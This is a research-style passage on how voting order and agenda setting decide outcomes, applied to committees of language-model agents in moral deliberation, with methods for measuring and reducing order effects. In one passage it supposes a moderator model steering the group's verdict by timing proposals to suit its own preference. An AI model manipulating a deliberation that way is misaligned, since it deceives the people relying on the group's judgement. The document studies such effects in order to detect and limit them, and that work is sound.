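The order of votes can also decide which of several competing proposals wins, even if no proposal follows from another and every agent has a consistent ranking. Suppose the three agents have finished judging the doctor who lied to a dying patient and now have to recommend a rule for the hospital. They have three proposals:

- A: doctors always tell dying patients the full truth.
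- B: doctors answer honestly if a patient asks, but volunteer nothing.
- C: each doctor decides what to say.

| | Ranking, best to worst | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | A, B, C | The more honesty, the better |
| Agent 2 | B, C, A | Patients should choose, and forcing the truth on them is worst |
| Agent 3 | C, A, B | Doctors know best, but B fails patients who are too frightened to ask |

### A majority cycle

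Agents 1 and 3 prefer A to B, agents 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and agents 2 and 3 prefer C to A. This is a majority cycle. Each agent can rank the proposals from best to worst, but the group can't, because for each proposal there is another that a majority prefers.

Suppose the moderator puts two proposals to a vote and then puts the winner against the third. Yang (2025), in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners*, calls this the amendment procedure and notes that it is common in countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom. Suppose also that the agents vote sincerely, each choosing the proposal it prefers in each vote. If A and B meet first, A wins and then loses to C. If B and C meet first, B wins and then loses to A. If A and C meet first, C wins and then loses to B.

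In a three-way cycle, the proposal that enters last always wins, because it faces only the winner of the first vote, which is always the proposal it can beat. A moderator who knows the agents' rankings can therefore decide the result by choosing which proposal to put last. This advantage does not depend on persuasion or on where a proposal appears in a text.

### Voting with foresight

Agents that think ahead vote differently. Suppose they vote first between A and B, then between the winner and C. A would lose to C and B would beat C, so the first vote decides whether C or B wins overall. Agents 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so they vote for B, and B becomes the hospital's rule.

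| Order of votes | Winner if agents vote sincerely | Winner if agents vote with foresight |
|---|---|---|
| A against B, then the winner against C | C | B |
| B against C, then the winner against A | A | C |
| A against C, then the winner against B | B | A |

Foresight changes the winner in every order, but the moderator can still choose the winner because each proposal wins in one of the three orders. A moderator who wants B should put B last if the agents vote sincerely and C last if they think ahead.

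A single agent that looks ahead can change the result. In the first order, agent 2 already votes for B, so agent 1 can make B win by voting against A, its own favourite. To see why it should, agent 1 has to know how the others rank the proposals, which it often would in a simulated deliberation because the transcript contains their views.

*Sequential voting and agenda manipulation* (Barberà and Gerber, 2017) cites a letter by Pliny the Younger from AD 105 as early evidence that people understood how the order of votes can decide which option wins. A consul had died, possibly killed by his freedmen, and the Roman Senate had to decide what to do with them. Some senators wanted to acquit them, some to banish them and some to execute them. Pliny favoured acquittal and insisted on a single vote among all three options, so that the two harsher groups could not combine against him. The senator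 who had proposed execution then dropped his proposal and supported banishment.

### One proposal at a time

The moderator could instead ask the agents to accept or reject each proposal in turn. The first one that a majority accepts wins, and if they reject all but the last, the last wins by default. This is the successive procedure, which Yang notes is widespread in European parliaments, including those of Germany and Denmark.

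As Barberà and Gerber point out, what counts as a sincere vote is less obvious here, because a vote to reject a proposal doesn't specify what should replace it. Agents might accept a proposal only if they prefer it to everything still to come. In that case, the first proposal in the cycle always fails, because only one agent ranks it top.

If the agents look ahead, the first proposal always passes. Suppose the order is A, B, C. If the agents reject A, B will pass, because a majority prefers B to C. The vote on A is therefore a choice between A and B, which A wins. Putting a favoured proposal first can guarantee its defeat or its success, depending on how far ahead the agents look.

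### An option that beats every other

The order of votes matters much less if there is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in a majority vote between the two. Under the amendment procedure with sincere votes, such an option wins every vote from the time it enters, so the moderator can't change the outcome by choosing when it enters.

This protection depends on the procedure. Suppose the agents have different views from before, and B is a compromise.

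| | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Agent 1 | A, B, C |
| Agent 2 | C, B, A |
| Agent 3 | B, A, C |

B beats both A and C by two votes to one, so it wins under the amendment procedure in every order. But if the moderator asks the agents to accept or reject B first, agent 1 may reject it in the hope of getting A, and agent 2 in the hope of getting C. B then fails, and A wins because agents 1 and 3 prefer it to C. If the moderator puts B last, A and C both fail and B wins. Yang gives a similar example with four options, in which the Condorcet winner loses because it comes first.

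Foresight would save the compromise. Agent 2 would see that rejecting B leads to A, its least favourite, and would accept B. Barberà and Gerber prove that this holds in general. If all the agents vote with foresight, the order makes no difference under either procedure exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. (For votes that require more or less than a simple majority, they use a generalised definition of a Condorcet winner.)

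When there is none, the successive procedure gives the moderator at least as many possible results as the amendment procedure, and sometimes more. One of their examples has four options, here called D, E, F and G.

| | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Agent 1 | G, D, E, F |
| Agent 2 | E, F, G, D |
| Agent 3 | F, G, D, E |

Suppose the moderator asks about D, then E, then F, with G as the default. The agents work backwards from the last vote, where they would choose F over G, so rejecting E would lead to F. A majority prefers E to F, so rejecting D would lead to E. A majority also prefers D to E, so the agents accept D in the first vote, even though all three prefer G to D. If the agents vote with the same foresight under the amendment procedure, no order can produce D.

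Requiring a larger majority doesn't reliably limit the moderator's control over the result. Barberà and Gerber find that a simple majority gives the widest range of cases in which order has no effect, but once order does matter, no single threshold always leaves the moderator the fewest outcomes to choose from. In their model, an earlier option needs enough votes to defeat a later one. If all three votes were required in the original cycle, no option could defeat a later one, so the last would always win.

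### From any policy to any other

With three proposals, a moderator can choose among only three results. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that the range of results can be unlimited if the group chooses from a continuous set of policies.

McKelvey's theorem treats policies as points in a space with at least two dimensions, such as how much doctors disclose and how much say the family has. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers policies closer to it. If no point is a Condorcet winner, a finite chain of proposals connects any policy *x* to any other policy *y*, and a majority prefers each proposal in the chain to the one before. A Condorcet winner is unusual in such a space because the voters' ideal points have to balance around it in every direction.

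An agenda setter can therefore lead the group to any policy, even one that every voter likes less than the one they started with. But the setter has to know what the voters want and be free to propose any policy, and the voters have to treat each vote as if it were the last.

Dividing a resource can produce similar chains. Suppose three agents, each representing one group of patients, have to divide 100 doses of a scarce drug.

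| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 34 | 33 | 33 | |
| First proposal | 0 | 34 | 66 | Agents 2 and 3 |
| Second proposal | 1 | 0 | 99 | Agents 1 and 3 |

After two majority votes, nearly all the doses went to one group. Agent 2 gave up an almost equal division for one extra dose and then lost everything. If it had anticipated the second proposal, it would have rejected the first.

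### A setter who proposes in real time

Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) show in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* that foresight often doesn't protect a group from its agenda setter if the setter can wait for each result before making the next proposal. Their example has four policies, three voters and a setter who doesn't vote. Policy Z is in force at the start.

| | Ranking, best to worst |
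|---|---|
| Setter | W, X, Y, Z |
| Voter 1 | Z, W, X, Y |
| Voter 2 | X, Y, Z, W |
| Voter 3 | Y, Z, W, X |

If the voters were short-sighted, the setter could propose Y, then X, then W, and each would win a majority against the policy before it. If the voters think ahead and the setter has to announce a fixed list of proposals, the best policy the setter can get is X, by proposing X and then Y.

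Now suppose there are three rounds and no fixed list. The voters know that in the last round the setter will propose its favorite among the policies that can beat the one in force. It will propose Y if Z is in force, X if Y is in force, and W if X is in force.

In the first round, the setter proposes Y. If it passes, the setter will use the next two rounds to move from Y to X and then from X to W. If it fails, the setter will use them to move from Z to Y and then from Y to X. The vote on Y is therefore a choice between W and X as the final result. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W, so Y passes. They face the same choice in the next two rounds and vote for the setter's proposal each time.

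The group ends with W, the setter's favourite, although all three voters prefer Z, the policy they started with. They can't keep Z by voting against Y, because the setter would make another proposal.

Ali and colleagues call a choice manipulable if, for every policy other than the setter's favourite, both the setter and a majority prefer some other policy. With a finite number of policies and no ties in anyone's ranking, a setter facing a manipulable choice always gets its favourite if the number of rounds is at least one fewer than the number of policies. If the choice isn't manipulable, there is at least one starting policy from which the setter can't get its favourite. Dividing a fixed amount is manipulable, and choosing a point in a space with three or more dimensions almost always is too.

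A Condorcet winner also limits this power. No other option can win a majority against it, so the choice can be manipulated only if the Condorcet winner is the setter's favourite.

The setter's power also depends on the deadline. Ali and colleagues cite earlier models in which the group can reconsider indefinitely and the setter has much less power. Simulated deliberations often have a fixed number of rounds, so a moderator model that drafts each new proposal after seeing the last vote would be in much the same position as the setter. To use that power, it would also need a preference about the outcome and the ability to plan around the agents' rankings.

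### A flying club and laboratory committees

Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, describe an attempt to control a real vote. They belonged to a flying club that had to decide how many aircraft to keep and of what types. Earlier meetings had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and members disagreed strongly about those. The club would choose by majority vote at one meeting. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda, and the club chose a fleet they favoured.

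A meeting can't compare hundreds of fleets two at a time, so an agenda has to divide them into groups. In *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, an earlier version of the work, Levine and Plott (1975) argue that these groupings are a major influence on what voters choose.

In the hospital cycle, the winner could depend on which of two reasonable questions the moderator asks first. Suppose each agent votes for the group that contains its favourite proposal. If the moderator first asks whether the hospital should have a fixed rule (A or B) or leave the decision to doctors (C), agents 1 and 2 vote for a fixed rule, and A then beats B. If the moderator first asks whether doctors must volunteer the truth (A) or not (B or C), agents 2 and 3 vote that doctors need not, and B then beats C.

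The flying club is a single case, and nobody knows what it would have chosen under another agenda, so Plott and Levine also ran several series of laboratory experiments. They concluded that it seems possible to control a decision through the agenda alone "within a range of circumstances", but that the limits of that range were still unknown.

Other experiments from the same period suggest one limit on the effect of voting order. *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978) compared many theories against the choices of committees whose members had relatively fixed preferences and decided by majority rule. The theory that consistently did best predicted that a committee would choose an option no majority wanted to replace, if there was one.

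Order can also matter without a cycle if members trade votes. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy (2020) had committees of three vote on three separate proposals. Each proposal gave one member six points and took two points from each of the others. Purely selfish members would reject all three because each hurts a majority, but everyone would gain two points if all three passed.

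The committees often passed early proposals because some members supported them hoping the proposer would return the favour. The later a member's own proposal came, the fewer votes that member had left to offer in return, but the more the others could gain by breaking their side of the bargain. In some committees a chair chose the order, and most chairs did so for their own benefit. Members whose proposals came last supported the chair less often, but the drop in support was too small to stop this. Chairs benefited most from controlling the order when everyone could see how each member had voted.

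Controlling the order of votes doesn't always help the chair. *Storable Votes and Agenda Order Control* (Casella, 2008) studied committees in which each member had one bonus vote to use on any proposal in a series. In theory, the chair could gain by using the order to signal which proposals mattered most, but participants had trouble working out such strategies, and their payoffs were effectively the same as if nobody had controlled the order.

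### How often cycles occur

Three agents who each pick one of the six possible rankings of three options at random can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. A cycle arises only if the agents hold the three different rankings in the hospital example, or those three rankings reversed. Each set can be distributed among the agents in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%, produce a cycle.

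For large groups, the chance that a given option beats both others approaches 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/2π, or 30.4%. The 1/3 is the correlation between the option's two results, which means that an option that does well against one rival tends to do well against the other. Any of the three options can be the Condorcet winner, so the chance that there is one is three times that, or 91.2%, and the chance of a cycle is 8.8%. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) derives a general formula that gives the 91.2% figure for three options.

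More options make a Condorcet winner less likely. With four options, the chance of having no Condorcet winner doubles, to 11% for three agents and 17.5% for very large groups. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) shows that for three agents and a large number of options, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of options, so four times as many options would halve that chance.

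*The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) finds that cycles also become much more likely when every pair of options is almost tied. If each comparison among three options were like an independent coin toss, the chance of a cycle would be 25%, because two of the eight equally likely patterns are cycles.

But few groups have random preferences. *BallotRank* (2026) examined ranked ballots from real votes and found a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 American elections and 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections, but in only 73.6% of 22,309 online polls. Some of the remaining polls may have had ties instead of cycles. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) cites a review of 37 empirical studies, which concluded that cycles are possible but probably not widespread.

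One reason is that people often see the options as points on a scale. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged in a line so that each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite is then a Condorcet winner. In the example with the compromise, the line runs from A through B to C, and B wins. The cycle has no such line, because each of its three proposals is some agent's last choice, and the middle option in a line can't be anyone's last choice.

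Preferences about how severely to punish someone may well be single-peaked. The hospital rule is harder to fit on one scale because the agents care about different things: honesty, the patient's choice and the doctor's judgement. Moral disagreements like this may therefore be more prone to cycles than disagreements about degree, although the election figures don't measure how much more.

### Similar agents and opposing camps

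If two of three agents have the same ranking, their first choice beats everything else, so a cycle requires three different rankings, which copies of one model may seldom produce. Suppose there are three options, and each agent gives the model's usual ranking with probability *s* and otherwise picks one of the six possible rankings at random. With *q* = (1 − *s*)/6, the chance of a cycle is 6*q*²(*s* + 2*q*).

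| Probability of giving the usual ranking, *s* | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 50% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 0.6% |

*LLM Voting* (2024) found that models had less diverse preferences than people when they voted on which public projects to fund. Changing the randomness of the models' answers did not make the answers both diverse and human-like. The models tested are now old, but if newer ones show the same pattern, majority cycles should be rarer among copies of a model than among people.

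Assigning moral views can have the opposite effect. If each of three agents is equally likely to have any of the three rankings in the hospital cycle, and no others, the chance of a cycle rises to 22%. In a large group, it approaches certainty, because any two of the three camps together form a majority. A designer who gives each of the three agents a moral view that leads to a different one of these rankings makes the cycle certain, and it may recur in every similar case.

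These calculations also assume that each agent has a ranking. Wasson and colleagues found that models often failed to rank wrongs consistently, so a single model might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Three identical copies of that model would then produce the same cycle in unanimous votes, and the order of votes would decide the result even though the agents never disagreed.

### Moderators and committees of models

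No published experiment seems to have varied the voting order for a committee of language models whose majority preferences form a cycle. Kaesberg compared several kinds of ballot among models but did not vary the order of the votes.

The closest experiment is *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026). Three agents each represented a constituency and had instructions to get the best outcome for it. One agent, the agenda setter, made the final offer, and all three then voted on it. If the offer failed, a fallback plan took effect. GPT-4.1 played 18 games with eight possible plans each, under both majority and unanimity rules. In 12 of the games, the constituencies' interests conflicted and exactly one plan would have benefited all three. The agenda setter's role resembles that of a moderator deciding whether to put forward a compromise, but each game had only one binding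 vote, so the experiment could not vary the order of votes.

It is also unclear whether agents would vote with foresight. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) sets out a way to test part of this. It gives a model its preferences, the voting rule and the other votes, and compares its ballot with the best possible one, which a program calculates exactly. It also counts how often models misreport their preferences when they have nothing to gain. But each test involves a single election, while an agent in the hospital case has to work out how one vote will affect the next.

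A moderator could avoid a voting order by collecting complete rankings and comparing every pair of proposals at once, but would still decide which proposals to include. *The River Method* (2025) shows that under four such voting methods, adding a proposal can change the winner even if every voter ranks the new proposal below the same existing one. The River method avoids this problem.

The hospital cycle could serve as an experiment, because sincere and foresighted agents would choose different winners in every order. If the agents voted between A and B, and then between the winner and C, a win for C would suggest sincere voting and a win for B would suggest foresight. But C would also benefit if the agents favoured whatever they read last, so the experimenter would have to vary the order in which the two proposals in each vote are listed, as well as the order of the votes.

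## Measuring and reducing order effects

To separate an order effect from rerun noise, an experimenter has to run the same case several times in each order and check whether verdicts differ more often between orders than between runs in the same order.

### Separating order from rerun noise

The figures below are invented. Each case has two possible verdicts, and the last two columns give the chance that two runs disagree.

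| Invented case | "Permissible" when the utilitarian speaks first | "Permissible" when the utilitarian speaks last | Two runs in the same order disagree | Two runs in different orders disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear wrong | 5% | 5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| An evenly balanced case | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The doctor's lie | 70% | 40% | 45% | 54% |
| A case that order nearly decides | 95% | 15% | 17.5% | 81.5% |

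*The same-order figures are averages over the two orders.*

Order has no effect on the evenly balanced case, but if someone ran it once in each order, the two verdicts would differ half the time. Order shifts the doctor's case by 30 percentage points, but the two verdicts would differ only slightly more often, 54% of the time, so one run per order isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

With two verdicts, the gap between the last two columns is the square of the shift. A shift of 0.3 gives a gap of 0.09, or 9 points, and a shift of 0.1 gives a gap of only 0.01, or 1 point, so comparing the shares of each verdict directly is easier for a single case. The gap is more useful across many cases, because shifts in opposite directions cancel in the totals but their squares do not.

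Reruns are necessary even at zero temperature. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested copies of GPT-4o at that setting. When they asked 198 hard science questions three times in identical wording, 22.4% of the pairs of answers differed. In another test, they asked copies that had disagreed on a question to reconsider, without showing them any other answer. The copies changed 37% of their answers, compared with 47% when they were shown the other copies' answers. Counting every change after a discussion as conformity would therefore greatly overstate it.

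Reruns meant to measure noise have to keep the order fixed. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small GPT models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common verdict for their pair. But Yagubyan randomised which answer the judge read first, so this figure may include position bias as well as rerun noise.

Taking a majority over several runs reduces noise, but it can enlarge an order effect. In Yagubyan's data, a majority of 11 runs was usually enough to match the majority of all 50. In the invented doctor's case, the majority of 11 runs would be "permissible" 92% of the time in one order and 25% in the other. The gap between the orders would more than double compared with single runs, and each order's verdict would look more reliable.

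### Choosing which orders to run

Three agents can speak in only six orders, so an experimenter can run them all. Four agents have 24 orders, five have 120 and six have 720. For larger groups, it requires fewer runs to use a Latin square, a set of orders in which every agent speaks in every position exactly once.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | A | B | D | C |
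| Order 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Order 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Order 4 | D | A | C | B |

In this square, each agent also speaks directly after every other agent exactly once. A simple rotation (ABCD, BCDA and so on) balances positions but not neighbours. In a debate with several rounds, B would always speak directly after A, because whenever B opens a round, A has just closed the previous one. Neighbours can matter, since GPT-4.1 changed its moral verdicts more often when it spoke directly after Claude. Even the square balances neighbours only in the first round.

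A Latin square can also miss an effect that depends on the whole sequence. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's three-way debates, GPT had its largest effect when the speaking order was GPT, Gemini, Claude. Rotating the order GPT, Claude, Gemini would put every model in every position without producing that sequence.

When testing for order effects, the choice of which outcome to measure matters as much as the choice of which orders to compare. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) reports 87.2% accuracy with its usual order and 86.9% with a random order for each question, and concludes that its method is effectively insensitive to order. But accuracy would also stay the same if order changed many answers, as long as as many became right as became wrong. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) found that speaking order affected accuracy more than temperature or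 anonymity did, though the effect was small on five datasets. Neither result shows how many individual answers changed, which is what matters for a moral verdict.

### How many debates are enough?

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a change of order raises the share of "permissible" verdicts from *p*₁ to *p*₂, and runs separate, independent debates in each order. The number needed per order is roughly:

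*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor 7.85 comes from the usual thresholds of a 5% chance of a false alarm when order has no effect and an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the stated size.

| Shift in the share of "permissible" verdicts | Debates needed in each order |
|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 1,562 |
| 50% to 60% | 385 |
| 50% to 70% | 91 |

Estimating one percentage takes far fewer runs than comparing two. Kaesberg chose sample sizes that would put each accuracy score within 5 points of its true value 95% of the time, which takes at most about 385 questions. With 385 debates in each order, an experimenter would detect a 5-point shift less than 30% of the time. Small samples can also produce large differences by chance. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), three runs of one setup scored 44%, 55% and 46% on the same mathematics benchmark.

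Running the same cases in both orders takes fewer debates, because differences between cases no longer add noise. If a change of order turns 10% of cases from "wrong" to "permissible" and 5% the other way, the net shift is 5 points, and detecting it takes about 470 cases, or 940 debates instead of more than 3,100. If rerun noise raises those rates to 15% and 10%, detecting the shift takes about 780 cases.

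Repeated runs of the same case are no substitute for a range of cases. Running the doctor's case 1,562 times in each order would reveal a 5-point shift for that case, but would not show whether order matters in others. Running 100 cases 16 times each is also not equivalent to running 1,600 different cases.

### Sealed first verdicts

The simplest way to limit the first speaker's influence is to have every agent record a verdict before it reads anyone else's. This preserves independent opinions that a sequential debate would lose, and lets researchers check whether the discussion overturned the initial majority. In Kaesberg's experiment with copies of a small Llama 3 model, average accuracy on a set of reasoning questions was 58.3% when one agent answered first and the others improved on its answer, and 62.8% when every agent wrote its own first draft.

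An agent can still give way after sealing its verdict, and may do so far more often if it can't see that verdict. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) had models answer factual questions and then read the same wrong answer from several scripted peers. The small model Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer, and on 89% when the program replaced that answer with a note that the model had submitted one. Designers who seal verdicts should therefore consider showing each agent its own, although this may also make a mistaken agent harder to persuade.

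Agents could also vote in secret at the end. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), each agent gives a private answer and a public one in every round. If the two differ, the public vote overstates the agreement. Ni and Zou found signs of a similar gap inside the models. When asked for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, an agent might give in to peers who answer Rome. In three of the four models, agents that gave in still had clear internal traces of the country behind their original answer, such as Spain. These traces are not beliefs, but they suggest that the group had not fully replaced the agent's reasoning.

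If the group votes on the sealed verdicts without discussing them, speaking order can have no effect. On multiple-choice questions, skipping discussion may lose little accuracy. Hao and colleagues found that five copies of GPT-4o reached 76.2% accuracy by voting immediately, and 77.4% both after reading each other's reasoning and after each copy reconsidered alone. But the test used one round of discussion among identical models, and agents with different moral views might have more to learn from each other.

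### Parallel rounds

Parallel rounds hide each speaker's current contribution from the others in every round of the debate. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) describes a two-sided version that does this specifically to prevent a first-mover advantage. In Kaesberg's experiments, parallel rounds raised accuracy on the reasoning questions by 7.4 points over the sequential baseline. Part of that gain probably came from the independent first drafts, which parallel debate also requires.

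The statement listed last can still have an advantage, but shuffling the list separately for each reader prevents the same statement from always coming last. Parallel rounds also favour agents that rarely change their stance, such as GPT in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates, so switching to them can remove one model's advantage from speaking first but give another model an advantage.

### Random and rotating turns

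Drawing a new speaking order at random for each case gives every moral view an equal chance to speak first, but it does not make any single verdict less dependent on order. Suppose a group of three agents calls a doctor's lie permissible whenever the utilitarian agent speaks first and wrong whenever either of the other two does. Over 300 similar cases, the group would excuse about 100 doctors and condemn about 200, and two doctors who did exactly the same thing could receive opposite verdicts.

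Choosing one speaking order at random for each case is acceptable if the aim is to estimate how often a group excuses a certain kind of lie. It is much harder to defend if the verdict affects a particular person. Running every order for each case removes this element of chance, but with three agents it takes six times as many runs and may produce conflicting verdicts.

Changing the order between rounds takes less computation. Carro and colleagues presented their judges' arguments in one order in the first round of deliberation and in reverse in the second. The last agent then goes first, but only after the first round has influenced everyone.

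Agents can also compete for the next turn. *Interruptible Multi-Agent Debate* (Kimura, Fukuda and colleagues, 2026) had three copies of a small Llama model rate how urgently they needed to speak, and the copy with the highest rating spoke next. In one version, the program revealed each statement one sentence at a time so that the other copies could interrupt.

| Turn-taking | Accuracy when two of three agents start wrong | Accuracy when one of three starts wrong |
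|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 37.2% | 68.7% |
| Most urgent agent speaks next | 43.7% | 73.8% |
| Most urgent agent speaks next and can interrupt | 49.5% | 79.2% |

The comparison may make fixed order look worse than it is, because the agents that started with wrong answers always spoke first in that condition. A fixed order with a correct agent speaking first might have done much better. Urgency is also a questionable basis for choosing speakers in a moral debate. The prompt told agents to raise their urgency when they could correct an error, but agents with opposing moral views may each see an error in nearly everything the others say.

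### Asking a judge both ways

When a judge compares two finished arguments, a designer can use the swap test as a decision rule, accepting a winner only if the judge chooses it in both orders and otherwise recording a tie. This prevents an argument from winning just because of its position, but it doesn't help if the judge is consistently wrong about the content, and it can produce many ties. On 794 pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second, regardless of order, so the rule would have recorded a tie on all of them.

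Such ties are ambiguous because the arguments may be equally good, or position bias may have hidden the judge's preference. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, found a similar problem with judges' bias towards answers that display citations. Strict instructions to ignore citations removed the bias, but also led judges to declare ties when human annotators agreed that one answer was better. The judges still did well when one answer was plainly wrong, so the loss affected only closer comparisons, which are likely to include contested moral arguments.

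Repeating each order several times helps distinguish the causes of a tie. If the judge chooses the first argument almost every time, whichever it is, the tie comes from position bias. If its choices vary within each order, the judge is unsure. Feng and colleagues found that having judges write their own criteria before comparing answers reduced inconsistency between the two orders by 16.1%. Their measure counts both position bias and random variation, so it is unclear which the criteria reduced.

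### Estimating and subtracting position bias

A tie doesn't record how strongly the judge leaned each way. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) keeps this information by applying the arithmetic of the order-term model to scores. In each order, the judge gives a score from +2 (the argument presented first is much better) to −2 (the argument presented second is much better). Half the difference between the two scores is *q*, the judge's preference between the arguments, and half their sum is *b*, its preference for the first position.

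Suppose the judge gives +2 when the argument that the lie was permissible comes first, and +1 when it comes second. Then *q* is 0.5 and *b* is 1.5. The judge slightly prefers the permissive argument but favours the first position three times as strongly. The estimate is rough near the ends of the scale because the judge can't give a stronger score there.

Cai and colleagues estimate a position constant for each judge from many comparisons and then remove it. Averaging the results from the two orders treats the two arguments equally but, unlike this method, makes a clear preference look like a weak one. In the earlier example of a judge as biased as Haiku, the average chance of choosing the clearly better argument is 67%, compared with 98% without the position term.

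Removing a constant in this way assumes that position affects every pair in the same way. Huang's experiments with yes-or-no questions cast doubt on this assumption, because the direction of the bias could change with the option labels.

The same correction does not work for speaking order, because changing who speaks first changes what the other agents write. Subtracting the first verdict's influence from a transcript would not recover the arguments the agents would have made without it.

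### Making an agent less agreeable

A designer can try to make agents less sensitive to speaking order instead of changing it. *When Order Matters* tests this with prompts based on the Big Five, a standard model of personality. One Big Five trait, agreeableness, includes a readiness to accommodate other people's views. In these tests, the strong agent always spoke last, after two weaker ones.

| Change to the prompts | Strong agent's influence | Group accuracy |
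|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| Strong agent less agreeable | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| Strong agent less agreeable, weak agents more agreeable | 71.4% | 67.2% |

Making the strong agent less agreeable raised its influence by 9.55 points and the group's accuracy by 1.64 points. This recovered a little under half of the 21 points of influence that the agent lost by speaking last. Making the weak agents more agreeable as well raised the strong agent's influence further but lowered accuracy. The weak agents were sometimes right when the strong one was wrong, and the extra deference probably suppressed some of their corrections.

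The remedy depends on making the stronger agents less agreeable. When the researchers did this to the weak agents instead, accuracy fell by 2.4 points. A moral deliberation has no answer key for identifying the stronger agent, so making the utilitarian agent less agreeable would just favour utilitarianism.

Giving every agent the same instruction might make them resist good arguments along with bad ones. Hao and colleagues tried to reduce conformity regardless of which answer was correct. Their intervention prevented both helpful and harmful changes of mind and produced no detectable gain in accuracy. Kaesberg's instructions to be more critical raised average accuracy by only 1.1 points. When agents could share their reasoning but not their answers, accuracy fell by 6.4 points.

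Asking models to reason before they answer may be a less partisan option. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), instructions to think step by step lowered conformity from 13.3% to 6.7% on the same questions. The models still conformed most on the tasks they found hardest, so the effect of an early verdict could persist in contested cases.

### Remedies for agendas

None of these remedies helps when the order of sub-questions decides the result, because that can happen even if no agent influences another.

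One remedy is to decide before the case begins whether the reasons or the verdict comes first, so that nobody can choose the order after seeing the votes. But a designer who has assigned the agents' moral views may be able to predict the votes anyway. The order still decides the doctor's case, so it needs a justification that applies to other cases too.

The group could instead decide all the sub-questions at once by choosing one complete, consistent set of answers. One rule picks the set that differs least in total from the agents' own answers. In the doctor's case, this rule produces a three-way tie between the agents' own sets. Each differs from the other agents' sets on four answers in total, while the only other consistent set, which rejects all three claims, differs on five. One of the tied sets condemns the lie and two excuse it.

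Deciding everything together exposes the conflict but doesn't always resolve it. If the program breaks the tie by taking the first set on its list, order still decides the case. Counting disagreements about the verdict twice removes the set that condemns the lie, but then the designer's choice of weights decides the result.

A third possibility is to publish the outcome under every order. If the program has collected each agent's vote on every question, it can calculate all six results without running the models again. Readers would see that the lie was "wrong" in two orders and "not wrong" in four. These counts depend on how the designer divided the case, so readers shouldn't treat them as a vote of four to two. If the designer split the question about harm into two questions with the same votes, the lie would be "wrong" in a quarter of the orders instead of a third. If the agents discuss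 each question before voting, their answers may change with the order, so the experimenter has to run the discussion in every order.

### When to report that a verdict depends on order

A designer who finds that order matters can still choose one order and report the verdict it produces. This is reasonable if the order has an independent justification, such as a legal rule, and may be necessary if someone has to act before a deadline. In either case, the designer should name the order and state that other orders gave a different result.

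Without such a reason, "depends on order" is the more accurate result when the difference between orders clearly exceeds rerun noise. In the invented doctor's case, one could report that the group called the lie permissible in 70% of runs when the utilitarian spoke first and in 40% when it spoke last. Unlike a single verdict from a random draw, this would show reviewers that the group's support for the doctor depended partly on who spoke first, and they could go back to the arguments.

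If verdicts vary as much between runs with the same order as between orders, the group should be labelled undecided rather than order-dependent. For example, if the group excuses the doctor in 52% of runs in one order and 48% in another, the majority verdict changes, but the order has made little or no difference, and changing it would not settle the case. The experimenter should decide before the first run how large a shift counts as dependence on order, to avoid choosing the label that suits the result.
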